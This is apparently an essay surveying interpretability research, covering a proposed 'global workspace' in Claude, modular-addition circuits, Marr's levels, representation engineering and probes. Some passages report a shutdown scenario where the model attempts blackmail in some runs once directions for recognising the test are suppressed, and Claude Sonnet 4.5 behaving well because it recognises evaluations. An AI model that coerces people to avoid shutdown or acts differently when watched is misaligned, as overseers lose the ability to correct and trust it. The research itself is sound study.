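A concept can also succeed at first and later come into doubt. The concept of a "cortical column", a vertical group of neurons with similar responses, featured in research that won a Nobel Prize, but critics have since questioned whether the columns have any function.

Judging concepts by their results is sensible but hard to do early, because a usefully vague term at first looks much like a confused one. The conditions are easier to apply if researchers say which goal a term is meant to serve.

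### A "global workspace" in a language model

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that part of the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 works like a global workspace, a term borrowed from the science of consciousness. Some neuroscientists think the brain has such a workspace. In their theory, many specialised processes run in parallel without our awareness, and we become conscious of a piece of information when it enters the workspace, where the other processes can read it. Gurnee and colleagues are concerned only with access, meaning that information is available for report and reasoning, and take no position on whether the model has experiences.

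They began by looking for what the model is ready to put into words. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how a small change in the activations h at one position would affect the final layer's activations at that position and later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

Combining J with the step that turns final activations into word scores gives one direction for each word in the vocabulary. Adding a word's direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that word, now or later. The "J-space" part of an activation is its closest approximation using a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. This part never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

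The method selects directions by their effect on words, so we would expect them to affect what the model reports. They also affected reasoning that the model didn't put into words. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and the direction for "spider" is active although the word never appears. Swapping it for the direction for "ant" changes the answer to 6. In 50 questions of this type, such swaps gave the expected answer 70% of the time.

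Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-space matters more than other activity. They used a separate method to find directions for the unspoken concepts, then split each direction into a J-space part and a much larger remainder. In 90 questions, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as expected 61% of the time, while swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time. That fell to 6% when they also held the relevant J-space activity at its original values.

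Other tasks did not depend on the J-space. When the model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, it identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. It still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

### What the borrowed term adds

The theory gave researchers ideas for experiments that they might not have had from the measurements alone. A version of it developed by Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux inspired much of the work, according to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Anthropic invited Dehaene and Naccache to respond, and in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) they call the finding a landmark, though they have an obvious interest in a result that supports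 their theory. They also point out that two properties of the brain's workspace were missing. In the brain, information enters the workspace suddenly and completely, which they call ignition, and the workspace holds very little at once.

Gurnee and colleagues added tests of both properties after the first draft of the commentary. In one test, they replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. Activations in early layers followed the proportions of the mixture, but from about 38% of the way through the network they switched sharply to one country or the other. When the model read lists of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of them at any time, and only one or two in any single layer. Human working memory holds three or four items by most estimates. Dehaene and Naccache think it is still unclear whether the model's limits resemble human ones.

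By the standards of Haueis and Margulies, then, the term has been useful for generating predictions, but it is less useful for telling which tasks will need the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that don't need it "automatic", but acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks these will be. Suppressing the most active J-space directions barely affected performance on multiple-choice exam questions, while performance on trivia questions fell below that of a smaller model. A psychologist might not call answering the exam questions the more automatic task. Buzsáki's argument gives reason to expect this kind of mismatch. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that "automatic" could be defined, for a language model, as not needing the J-space. But then it would be true by definition that automatic tasks don't need the J-space.

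### What it may wrongly suggest

The model doesn't share all of the brain's architecture, though a reader who knows the theory might assume it does. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found separate specialised processors, and a single pass through the network has no loops to sustain a thought. Dehaene and Naccache add that their theory predicts special neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space consists of directions in the same neurons that carry everything else.

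The term also suggests consciousness. For Dehaene and Naccache, entering the workspace is all there is to becoming conscious of something, so anyone who adopts the term together with their theory is committed to much more than Gurnee and colleagues claim. Dehaene and Naccache urge caution about comparisons with the human mind, yet they describe the swapping experiments as exchanging "conscious contents". *J-Space* (2026), an article published on the website Hugging Face a week after the paper, mentions headlines saying that the researchers had found consciousness. One can describe the experiments without the disputed term by saying that swapping certain directions changes the model's reports and inferences but not its ability to continue a text. "Report" and "inference" are also functional concepts, but their meaning doesn't depend on a theory of consciousness.

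Calling the contents of the J-space "thoughts" raises the problem that Chalmers identified. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that learns from emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Before the model had written anything, the active directions included "leverage", "threatening" and "murder". Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model considering coercion. But "fake" and "fictional" had also been active, and the unaltered model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs on six versions of the scenario. When the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Recognizing that the scenario was artificial therefore seems to have had some influence on the model's behavior. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds a collection of words but not how the model combines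 them. "Leverage" could be part of a plan to use the affair, or part of a suspicion that someone is testing whether the model would use it.

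## How do the levels of analysis constrain one another in practice?

Small networks trained to do arithmetic are a good place to see how claims about a task, an algorithm and a set of weights constrain one another. There is much less room for argument about what they are doing than when a language model is described with words such as "thought" and "workspace". Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out in unusual detail how a small transformer adds modulo 113.

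### From 50 + 80 to 17

In addition modulo 113, the numbers wrap round after 112, so 50 + 80 gives 17 instead of 130. The transformer had four attention heads followed by a single layer of 512 neurons. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and ended up answering nearly all the others correctly as well. It does this by treating numbers as positions on a circle:

1. It turns each number n into the angle 2πkn/113, which it stores as a cosine and a sine. Here k is a whole number called the frequency, and adding 1 to n moves the position by k/113 of a turn.
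2. It combines the angles x and y of the two inputs, using cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching rule for sines.
3. It scores each possible answer c by the cosine of the difference between the angle of a + b and the angle of c. This cosine is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other answer.

At frequency 14, for example, 50 sits 22/113 of a turn round the circle and 80 sits at 103/113. Together they make 125/113, which is 12/113 past a full turn, and that is exactly where 17 sits. But 25 is right beside it at 11/113, so a network with only this frequency could hardly tell the two answers apart. The transformer uses five frequencies and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, the scores for three possible answers are:

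| Frequency | 17 | 18 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

### What came from the task and what came from the weights

The researchers had chosen the task but didn't know the algorithm. According to the paper's list of contributions, Tom Lieberum found a "surprising periodicity" inside the network early in the work, and Neel Nanda then worked out the algorithm from the weights. The periodicity is a regular rise and fall in a neuron's activation as one input goes from 0 to 112. This was a reason to try Fourier analysis, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six were noticeable in the embedding, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five.

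Inspecting the parts therefore suggested the algorithm, but it relied on knowing the task. The waves appear only if one lists the inputs in numerical order, and the weights contain no labels showing which input is 0 and which is 1. Someone who didn't know that the inputs were numbers might still have found points arranged in a circle, much as Claude found two groups of outputs in Ahmed's image classifier, but would have had to work out what the circle was for.

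Once Nanda and colleagues had a candidate algorithm, they could use it to predict what else they would find in the weights. An algorithm with five frequencies needs five cosines and five sines, so the weights that turn neuron activations into scores should depend on only ten directions. The weights matched this prediction except for a remainder less than 0.55% of their size. The activations along each direction should also follow the cosine or sine of the angle of a + b, and those curves accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation.

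To check that the network uses these waves, the researchers also removed frequencies from its scores. Removing any of the five frequencies made the network's error much larger, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five reduced the error by 70%. When the researchers replaced the activations of 433 neurons with formulas made of sines and cosines of a single frequency, the error rose by only 3% and accuracy didn't change. The other 79 neurons fitted such formulas less well.

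Knowing the algorithm also helped Nanda and colleagues explain how the network had learned. For thousands of passes through the training pairs, the network answered those pairs perfectly but failed on new ones. Then it abruptly improved on new pairs, a pattern called grokking. The researchers tested earlier versions of the network both with only the five frequencies and without them. The circular algorithm had formed gradually between about pass 1,400 and pass 9,400, while performance on new pairs stayed flat. The abrupt improvement came afterwards, as the network lost the answers it had memorised. Test scores alone could not have revealed the gradual change, and nobody could have chosen the measurements without knowing which frequencies mattered.

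### The clock and the pizza

Knowing the task and one network's algorithm for it doesn't tell a researcher which algorithm another network will use. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers to add modulo 59 and concluded that some used a different algorithm from the others.

Zhong and colleagues called the algorithm described above the Clock, because people use it to work out that three hours after ten is one o'clock. The Clock has to multiply numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b. Attention makes this possible, because a head multiplies what it reads by a weight that can depend on the input. In some networks, they fixed the attention weights so that the attention layer could only add the two inputs together. These networks also learned to add perfectly.

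Zhong and colleagues proposed that the networks use a procedure called the Pizza, which starts from the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 8 and 6 lies towards 7, and the midpoint between 3 and 11 lies towards 1. Both pairs add up to 2 on a clock, and every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line through 1 and 7. Every other answer has its own line. The network therefore has to find the line closest to the midpoint, as if it were finding a slice of pizza.

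This requires absolute values, which ordinary neurons can easily compute, instead of multiplication. The halfway point's angle, t, is half the angle of the sum, or half a turn away from that, so the network has to double t. The expression |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and adding half a turn to t doesn't change its value.

The two algorithms give different scores to an answer c. With w standing for 2πk/59, the scores are:

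- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the halfway point's distance from the centre, which is close to zero when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the halfway point between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the halfway point between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. A network that uses the Pizza with a single frequency should therefore fail on pairs whose numbers are a certain distance apart.

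Zhong and colleagues tested this by reducing each network's embedding to one circle at a time. The network with fixed attention then got every answer wrong at certain differences between a and b, while the accuracy of the network with ordinary attention did not depend on the difference. The Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores of the network with fixed attention, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. This network was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% of the time with three. Using several circles compensates for the weakness of each, because a pair that is opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

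"The Clock and the Pizza" also reports experiments on networks whose attention was partly fixed. When attention could vary more, the networks switched quite sharply from learning the Pizza to learning the Clock, and in wider networks attention had to vary more before this switch occurred. The implementation therefore constrains the algorithm, because a network is more likely to learn a method whose steps its parts can easily carry out.

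Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly arranged the numbers in circles by the study's strict criterion. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain those models' algorithms.

### Were they different algorithms after all?

Two later papers with overlapping authors dispute this account. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out a single, more abstract algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13 is 10.

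Since 113 is prime, it can't be split up this way, but the frequencies play a similar role. For the sum of 50 and 80, frequency 14 gives its highest score to 17 and almost as high a score to 9 and 25, eight away on either side. The scores fall gradually with further steps of eight. Each of the other frequencies gives high scores to a different set of numbers, but they all score 17 highest. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed for the right answer to clearly stand out grows only logarithmically with the modulus. When they trained networks on moduli of very different sizes, the number of frequencies followed that pattern.

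McCracken and colleagues reached this description by moving back and forth between levels. They started from the mathematics of the task and expected that, for a modulus that isn't prime, a network would learn the theorem itself. The networks did favour frequencies that divide the modulus exactly, but often learned only one of these, along with frequencies that don't divide it. Neurons with either kind of frequency behaved in much the same way, so the team loosened their description of the algorithm to cover both.

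Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock does not arise naturally. They downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, one labelled Clock and the other Pizza. They grouped all the neurons that shared a frequency, rather than examining neurons one at a time. If a network used the Clock, the inputs to such a group should trace the edge of a circle. In both networks, the inputs filled a disc, as the Pizza's halfway points do, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation.

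Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained hundreds of networks and compared which pairs of numbers activated each neuron most. The results for fixed and ordinary attention were almost the same, though the small difference was statistically significant. A third design, which kept the two inputs separate instead of adding them, produced a doughnut-shaped surface. They point out that adding the positions of the two inputs reduces this surface to the disc, and they interpret all these networks as using one family of shapes.

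This seems to correct the description of the Clock networks, but it doesn't remove every difference that Zhong and colleagues measured. On their scale from 0 to 1, where a low value means that the score for the right answer depends heavily on the difference between a and b, their typical Pizza network had a value of 0.17 and their typical Clock network 0.85. Whether this makes them two algorithms or one algorithm with two implementations depends on how much detail an "algorithm" should include. The abstract description is enough to explain why networks use several frequencies, but predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires knowing how strongly its scores depend on the difference between a and b.

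Attempts to extend the explanation to other tasks have had mixed results. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports that networks which add more than two numbers also rely on waves, which fits the original explanation. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) applied the explanation to other mathematical operations with a similar structure, such as combining two rearrangements of a list. According to McCracken and colleagues, later researchers trained networks on rearrangements under identical conditions and found a different mechanism. The tasks' shared mathematics had suggested a shared algorithm, but the networks' weights did not support this.

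Researchers are also still working out why training produces waves. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers an account of how two-layer networks arrive at the finished algorithm through training. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that existing theory describes the weights as waves from the start, and so assumes the connection between waves and modular addition that it should explain. The paper tries to derive the waves from the training data instead.

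### What the frameworks recommend

Several papers from 2024 recommend combining levels as a general method. Vilas and colleagues describe mutual constraints, where a result at one level suggests what to look for at another. A list of plausible operations narrows the search for components, and knowledge of what the components can do rules out some operations. If the operations and components don't match well, researchers should consider dividing up either one differently.

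They illustrate this with research on speech. Scientists had long thought that recognising speech involves cutting a continuous sound into segments. When they looked for this operation in the brain, they made more progress by studying rhythms in the activity of large groups of neurons than by tracing the connections between individual neurons. So the operation they were looking for affected which parts they studied. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues made a similar choice when they studied groups of neurons that share a frequency.

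Bottom-up work also involves choices about which parts to examine and which responses to record. Vilas and colleagues want researchers to state the assumptions behind these choices so that others can test them. They also warn that researchers doing such work usually start with small problems in small networks and assume, without any guarantee, that their methods will scale up. The same concern applies to the modular addition analysis, which Nanda and colleagues say took a great deal of manual effort on a simple task that the network solves with a single circuit.

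He and colleagues, who wrote at about the same time as Vilas and colleagues, show what the levels would mean for a harder case, that of a language model that deceives people. They list a set of questions for each level:

- **Computational:** What counts as lying for an AI system, and what purpose does deception serve in the model's behaviour as a whole? Which inputs and internal states determine whether the model lies?
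- **Algorithmic:** How does the model represent the true state of the world and an intention to deceive, and how do these combine to produce an answer?
- **Implementation:** Which circuits carry out the algorithm? Does the model keep these representations in particular places or spread them throughout the network?

They think that most interpretability research has dealt with implementation and some has begun to deal with algorithms, but that the computational level, perhaps the most important, "remains relatively underexplored".

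The example of lying is a set of questions rather than a finding, but an answer at one level would affect the others. Suppose we decide that a lie requires the model to represent the truth and say something else. Then a component that is active whenever the model says something false can't be called a component for lying on that basis alone, because it would also be active when the model is mistaken. Researchers would need to find a representation of the truth that is present while the model says the opposite, and show that the model uses it. If they found no such representation in a model that regularly misled people, they might have to reconsider the definition, because a model could perhaps learn to say whatever earns approval without keeping track of what is true.

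Modular addition needs no discussion of what the task is, because everyone agrees on what it means to add two numbers. A task this precise can rule out most algorithms before anyone looks at the weights. The levels constrain each other less in the cases where researchers most need help, because the tasks there are vague and rule out very few algorithms.

Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of interpretation within the study of algorithms. Semantic interpretation identifies the properties a network represents, and algorithmic interpretation identifies the operations it performs on them. This distinction is useful for comparing the Clock and the Pizza. Both begin with numbers placed on a circle, but the Clock multiplies and the Pizza takes an average. A probe that reads the numbers' positions from the embedding would work equally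 well on both networks, so it would not distinguish them.

Davies and Khakzar also argue that Marr's levels apply only trivially to a trained network until someone has interpreted it. Without an interpretation, the "representations" are just lists of activations and the "algorithm" is the complete calculation from input to output, which is true of any network. Other researchers had applied the levels to training instead. In a program that learns to play games, for example, the computational level would be choosing actions that earn the most reward, the algorithmic level would be the learning procedure, and the implementation would be the software and its settings. Davies and Khakzar accept that this approach may be useful to designers but point out that it doesn't address what the trained network has learned.

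This argument supports the role claim, because there was no informative algorithmic-level description of the transformer that adds modulo 113 until someone recognised cosines and angles. It also shows the limits of Marr's framework, which researchers can use to identify a level that lacks an informative description, but not to work out what that description should be.

### Did the frameworks produce any results?

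In 2024 the neuroscientist Jonathan Pillow objected that Marr's levels do not help working neuroscientists. The history of research on modular addition gives this objection some support. McCracken and colleagues discuss Marr's levels and cite both Vilas and He, but say the levels were "not formally used in our main analysis" and served as "a retrospective lens". They reached their result through a specific theorem about remainders and the discovery that the networks didn't quite follow it.

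The same is true of the best examples from other fields and earlier work. Jeffress's explanation of how animals locate sounds dates from 1948, decades before Marr described the levels. Wang and colleagues published their circuit for sentences about Mary and John two years before Vilas and colleagues proposed their framework. The experiments on a "global workspace" in Claude did come from a theory, but it was a theory about the brain with definite claims to test, which Marr's levels don't provide.

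One reply is that a framework can be useful without generating hypotheses. McCracken et al. found that the levels helped them understand why earlier studies of modular addition had disagreed. Some researchers had used "algorithm" for what happens at a single frequency, while McCracken et al. used it for the strategy of the whole network. Under this distinction, two networks can have the same strategy but different circuits. He et al. similarly want each study to state the level of its main claim, so that readers don't mistake a list of important neurons for an account of how a model does something. This benefit is more modest than a discovery, but it is worthwhile because such confusion is common.

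Angelou raised a different objection in 2025, that the levels are not cleanly separated in language models. Even small networks give some reason to take this seriously. If Zhong and colleagues are right, fixing the attention weights, which looks like a detail of implementation, changes the algorithm. Researchers also disagree about whether the Clock and the Pizza are two algorithms or one, and the answer depends on where the algorithm ends and its implementation begins.

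The levels can constrain one another only if one influences another, so this influence is no problem for people who recommend combining them. If the choice of attention had no effect on the algorithm, knowing the architecture would not help anyone guess the algorithm. The uncertain boundary between levels is more of a problem, because the claim that two networks use the same algorithm is incomplete until the researcher says which differences to ignore. Vilas and colleagues allow for this by treating the amount of detail in a description as separate from Marr's levels. A researcher can then describe one network's algorithm coarsely, as narrowing down the answer with several frequencies, or finely, as taking halfway points, and say which predictions each description supports.

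None of the results on modular addition clearly came from applying Marr's levels. This is only weak evidence against the frameworks, because the papers urging interpretability researchers to adopt them are recent and scientists seldom record what prompted an experiment. The questions about deception would be a fairer test of the frameworks. Those questions would prove useful if a definition of lying, worked out beforehand, led researchers to a component or an experiment they would otherwise have missed.

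## Can high-level concepts do the work without the low level?

Nobody has explained a large language model in as much detail as the small transformer that adds modulo 113. One response is to stop trying, which is roughly what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that researchers should begin with a model's large-scale characteristics and leave most of the neurons and circuits alone. This goes further than the role claim and the priority claim, because they think higher-level concepts are mostly sufficient by themselves.

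### The argument from complex systems

A complex system has a huge number of parts joined by many weak, nonlinear connections, and the whole has properties that a few of the parts would not have. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking molecules, and few psychologists explain behavior by adding up the contributions of single neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott classify today's AI models as complex systems too.

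They also argue that an advanced model is too large for a short explanation to fully capture what it does. The model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model could presumably have done the same job. A short explanation can keep the main patterns but loses the rare cases, where the risks often are.

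Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record, and call the returns on such research "roughly nonexistent". In one study, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision, barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. A team at DeepMind spent months on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, and found a group of components that seemed to be involved in one task. These components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

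Several of these failures come from accepting a description without testing it, which can happen at any level. The argument from size is convincing against a short explanation of everything a model does, but an account of how a model adds numbers doesn't have to cover how it writes poems. The argument also counts against high-level descriptions, which are even shorter. For example, a direction in activation space labelled "honesty" will also miss rare cases.

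Weather is easier to study at a high level than a language model is, because meteorologists know which large-scale quantities matter, such as pressure and temperature, and have equations that connect them. Nobody has an equivalent list for language models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues expect interpretability to need several levels of description, as biology does. Biologists study life at the level of molecules, whole systems and ecosystems, and use each level for different purposes.

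Hendrycks and Hiscott add that removing entire layers often leaves most of a model's behaviour intact, which they take as a sign that single components reveal little. Rushing and Nanda found similar resilience when they removed attention heads, but this resilience doesn't show which high-level description is correct.

### Reading and steering with a direction

Hendrycks and Hiscott favour an alternative called representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. He, Zou, Phan and colleagues presented it in *Representation Engineering* (2023) as a top-down approach inspired by cognitive neuroscience. Researchers give a model pairs of prompts that differ in one concept and compare the activations. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) divides the rest of the work into reading, which means locating the concept in the activations, and control, which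 means changing the activations to steer the model.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, a₁ and a₂, and the concept is honesty. A researcher asks two questions, each once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to lie:

| Question | Honest | Lying | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | (4, 6) | (2, 1) | (2, 5) |
| Cooking | (7, 4) | (3, 1) | (4, 3) |

The average difference is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). To read the concept, the researcher calculates

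score = 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂

The honest runs score 7.2 and 7.4, and the lying runs score 2.0 and 2.6, so a threshold of 4.8 separates them. A new run with activations (2, 2) scores 2.8, so it looks like lying. To steer it, the researcher multiplies the direction by five and adds it to the activations, which become (5, 6). This raises the score to 7.8.

The label "honesty" could still be wrong if, for example, a₁ depends only on prompt length, a₂ is the part connected with honesty, and the honest prompts happened to be longer. A long prompt with an instruction to lie might then produce (9, 1), which scores 6.2 and counts as honest. The researcher can discover this by adding pairs of prompts of equal length, but must first suspect that length matters.

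Representation engineering reads activations, so it isn't purely high-level. But it doesn't explain how the network computes the direction or what later components do with it. It also assumes the priority claim, since somebody must have the concept before writing the prompts. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that they and others have used it to make models more honest, more resistant to attacks and less knowledgeable about dangerous subjects, though their article gives no figures.

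Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (late 2025) describes a success at Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour and found that the rate had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising an evaluation, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and features from sparse autoencoders worked no better.

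The DeepMind team emphasises that the researchers did this with a very incomplete understanding of the model. But the team also says that a central difficulty in such work is verifying that the original behaviour depended on recognising the test, and that the change isn't a side effect of the intervention. In the two-number example, subtracting the honesty direction also lowers a₁, which disturbs anything that depends on the length of the prompt. So steering can change behaviour as intended even when the direction's label is doubtful.

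### Simple probes against learned features

If a network's own features are the right units, they ought to help with practical tasks. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this, in which they tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests from the activations of a Gemma 2 model with nine billion weights. They compared a linear probe with probes that could use only a few entries from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. The linear probe scores the activations much as in the honesty example, but learns its weights from labelled requests.

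Smith and colleagues trained the probes on 4,046 examples. Some harmful requests contained jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a model's refusal. The hardest test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. They expected the dictionary entries to do better on this test, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful features should have had less opportunity to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

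Instead, the linear probe generalized better. It scored 1.0 on the training data and more than 0.999 on the new data, where 1 means that every harmful request ranks above every harmless one. No single dictionary entry could fit even the training data well. About 20 entries together could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new data. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The dictionary entries did worse partly because the autoencoder discards relevant information. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's approximation of the activations, instead of the activations themselves, scored less than 0.001 lower on the training data but 0.048 lower on the new data.

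The dictionary did help reveal a flaw in the linear probe's training data. While inspecting the dictionary entries that best separated the two kinds of request, Smith and colleagues found one that seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation. They cleaned the data before training the final probes. They doubt that they would have noticed the problem from linear probes alone, but think other methods could have revealed it.

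In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range of datasets. Dictionary entries occasionally did better than ordinary methods on a single dataset, but combining the two brought no consistent gain. The researchers could also find faults in the data without an autoencoder, for example by looking at the texts on which a linear probe was most active. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall that autoencoders repeatedly looked promising, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers tried harder to find a strong alternative.

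Kantamneni and colleagues also cite favourable results. Autoencoder features helped remove bias from a classifier in some research, and in other research they worked better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing a certain kind of code. Kantamneni and colleagues note that each study examined a single example and that the comparisons varied in rigour.

These experiments are strong evidence about detection. When researchers already know which concept they want to detect and have labelled examples, training a probe for it has worked better than first dividing up the activations without any concept in mind. But a probe's success shows only that the information is present in the activations. Smith and colleagues don't know whether Gemma treats harmful intent as a single concept or whether the probe combines many others, and they are unsure whether even a perfect autoencoder should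 be expected to beat the probe.

### Judging interpretability by its results

By the end of 2025, this and other disappointments had led the DeepMind team to turn from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. In this approach, researchers choose a proxy task, a measurable problem on today's models that stands in for a larger goal, and try the simplest methods first. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its example of how to do such research. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

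Autoencoders are the team's main example of what goes wrong without such a task. Google DeepMind researchers spent much of 2024 reducing the error in a dictionary's approximation of activations. Zero error would have been excellent, but nobody knew how useful it was to reduce the error without eliminating it. They learned more from asking whether a dictionary helped to detect harmful requests. They don't rule out complete reverse-engineering, which they call "one bet among several", but they want to judge it by practical results too.

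A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that curiosity drives important discoveries, and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more narrowly that if explanations have to compete with methods that ignore a model's internals, the research that survives will be whatever performs best, whether or not it explains anything.

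The DeepMind team answers that a proxy task can itself test understanding. In one experiment it cites, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who hadn't been told the goal tried to find it. Researchers can also test a claim about a mechanism by intervening on the model. If a single direction makes a model refuse harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply. This answer works for explanations that already make testable predictions, but it helps less with basic research that hasn't produced any yet.

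The two sides disagree less about the evidence than about how to divide their effort. Because mechanisms are often hard to guess, Lindsey and colleagues, including Nanda, recommend generating hypotheses with methods that impose few assumptions, then testing them with probes and interventions. The DeepMind team likewise considers autoencoders powerful for finding things that nobody was looking for, but recommends building a dataset instead once there is something specific to study.

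### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Addition is a useful case because people already have a high-level account of how to do it. When asked for 36 + 59, Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. It could get this from a memorised table, the method taught in school, or some other way. Asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens to make 9. Someone who saw only the model's behaviour and its own report would have a correct answer and a familiar explanation that fitted it.

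In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers reported a different process. They used an attribution graph to follow the features active during this sum, and plotted when each feature was active over all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found two paths running in parallel:

- **Rough size:** features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to one for a sum near 92.
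- **Last digit:** features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to one for a sum ending in 5.

The model combines the final digit, 5, with its estimate of about 92 to get 95, the only number ending in 5 that lies within five of 92. The school method also gets the final 5 by adding 6 and 9, but it finds the tens digit by carrying a 1, whereas the traced method uses the estimate of size.

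The researchers tested the graph by reversing the sign of a group of features. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 weakened the rest of the last-digit path but left the rough path mostly intact, including the features for a sum near 92. If the model had been carrying, disturbing the last digits should have disturbed the tens as well. The model now answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 produced 91, not the 92 that 6 plus 6 would suggest, so the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from the exact answers.

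This is good evidence that the two kinds of information contribute separately to this sum, and that the model's report left them out. It is weaker evidence that the model does no carrying at all, because the graph is incomplete. Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may come from the tools. Sutter and colleagues also found reason to doubt that a different model, Llama 3.1, used a supposed carry variable.

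The paths may not be the best description either. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three other language models and concluded that they represent numbers on a helix, a curve shaped like a coiled spring. Distance along the spring gives a number's size, and position around a coil that repeats every ten numbers gives its last digit. To add two numbers, the models combine their helices into a helix for the sum, using the Clock algorithm known from modular addition. At some layers, a helix with nine parameters fitted the activations better than a standard 27-dimensional approximation.

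Lindsey and colleagues suspect that attribution graphs break up such shapes. The transcoders used to build the graphs learn to preserve information but not geometry, so a smooth curve can become many separate features, each for one combination of digits. Both accounts separate a number's size from its last digit, so that part of the finding is more secure than the list of features.

A top-down search could easily have supported the wrong explanation. A researcher who believed the model's report might compare sums that need a carry, such as 36 + 59, with sums that don't, such as 36 + 51. Any network that adds correctly must treat these sums differently, so a direction separating them would probably exist, and the researcher could label it "carrying". Studying the model's mistakes might have been more informative. Forgetting a carry always makes the answer ten too low, whereas a poor estimate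 of size can make it ten too low or too high.

### What each level has been good for

A high-level description is often enough to predict what a model will do with familiar inputs. Anyone who knows that Claude can add will expect it to answer 95 when asked for 36 + 59, and Claude's false explanation that it carried the one leads to the same prediction as the mechanism researchers traced.

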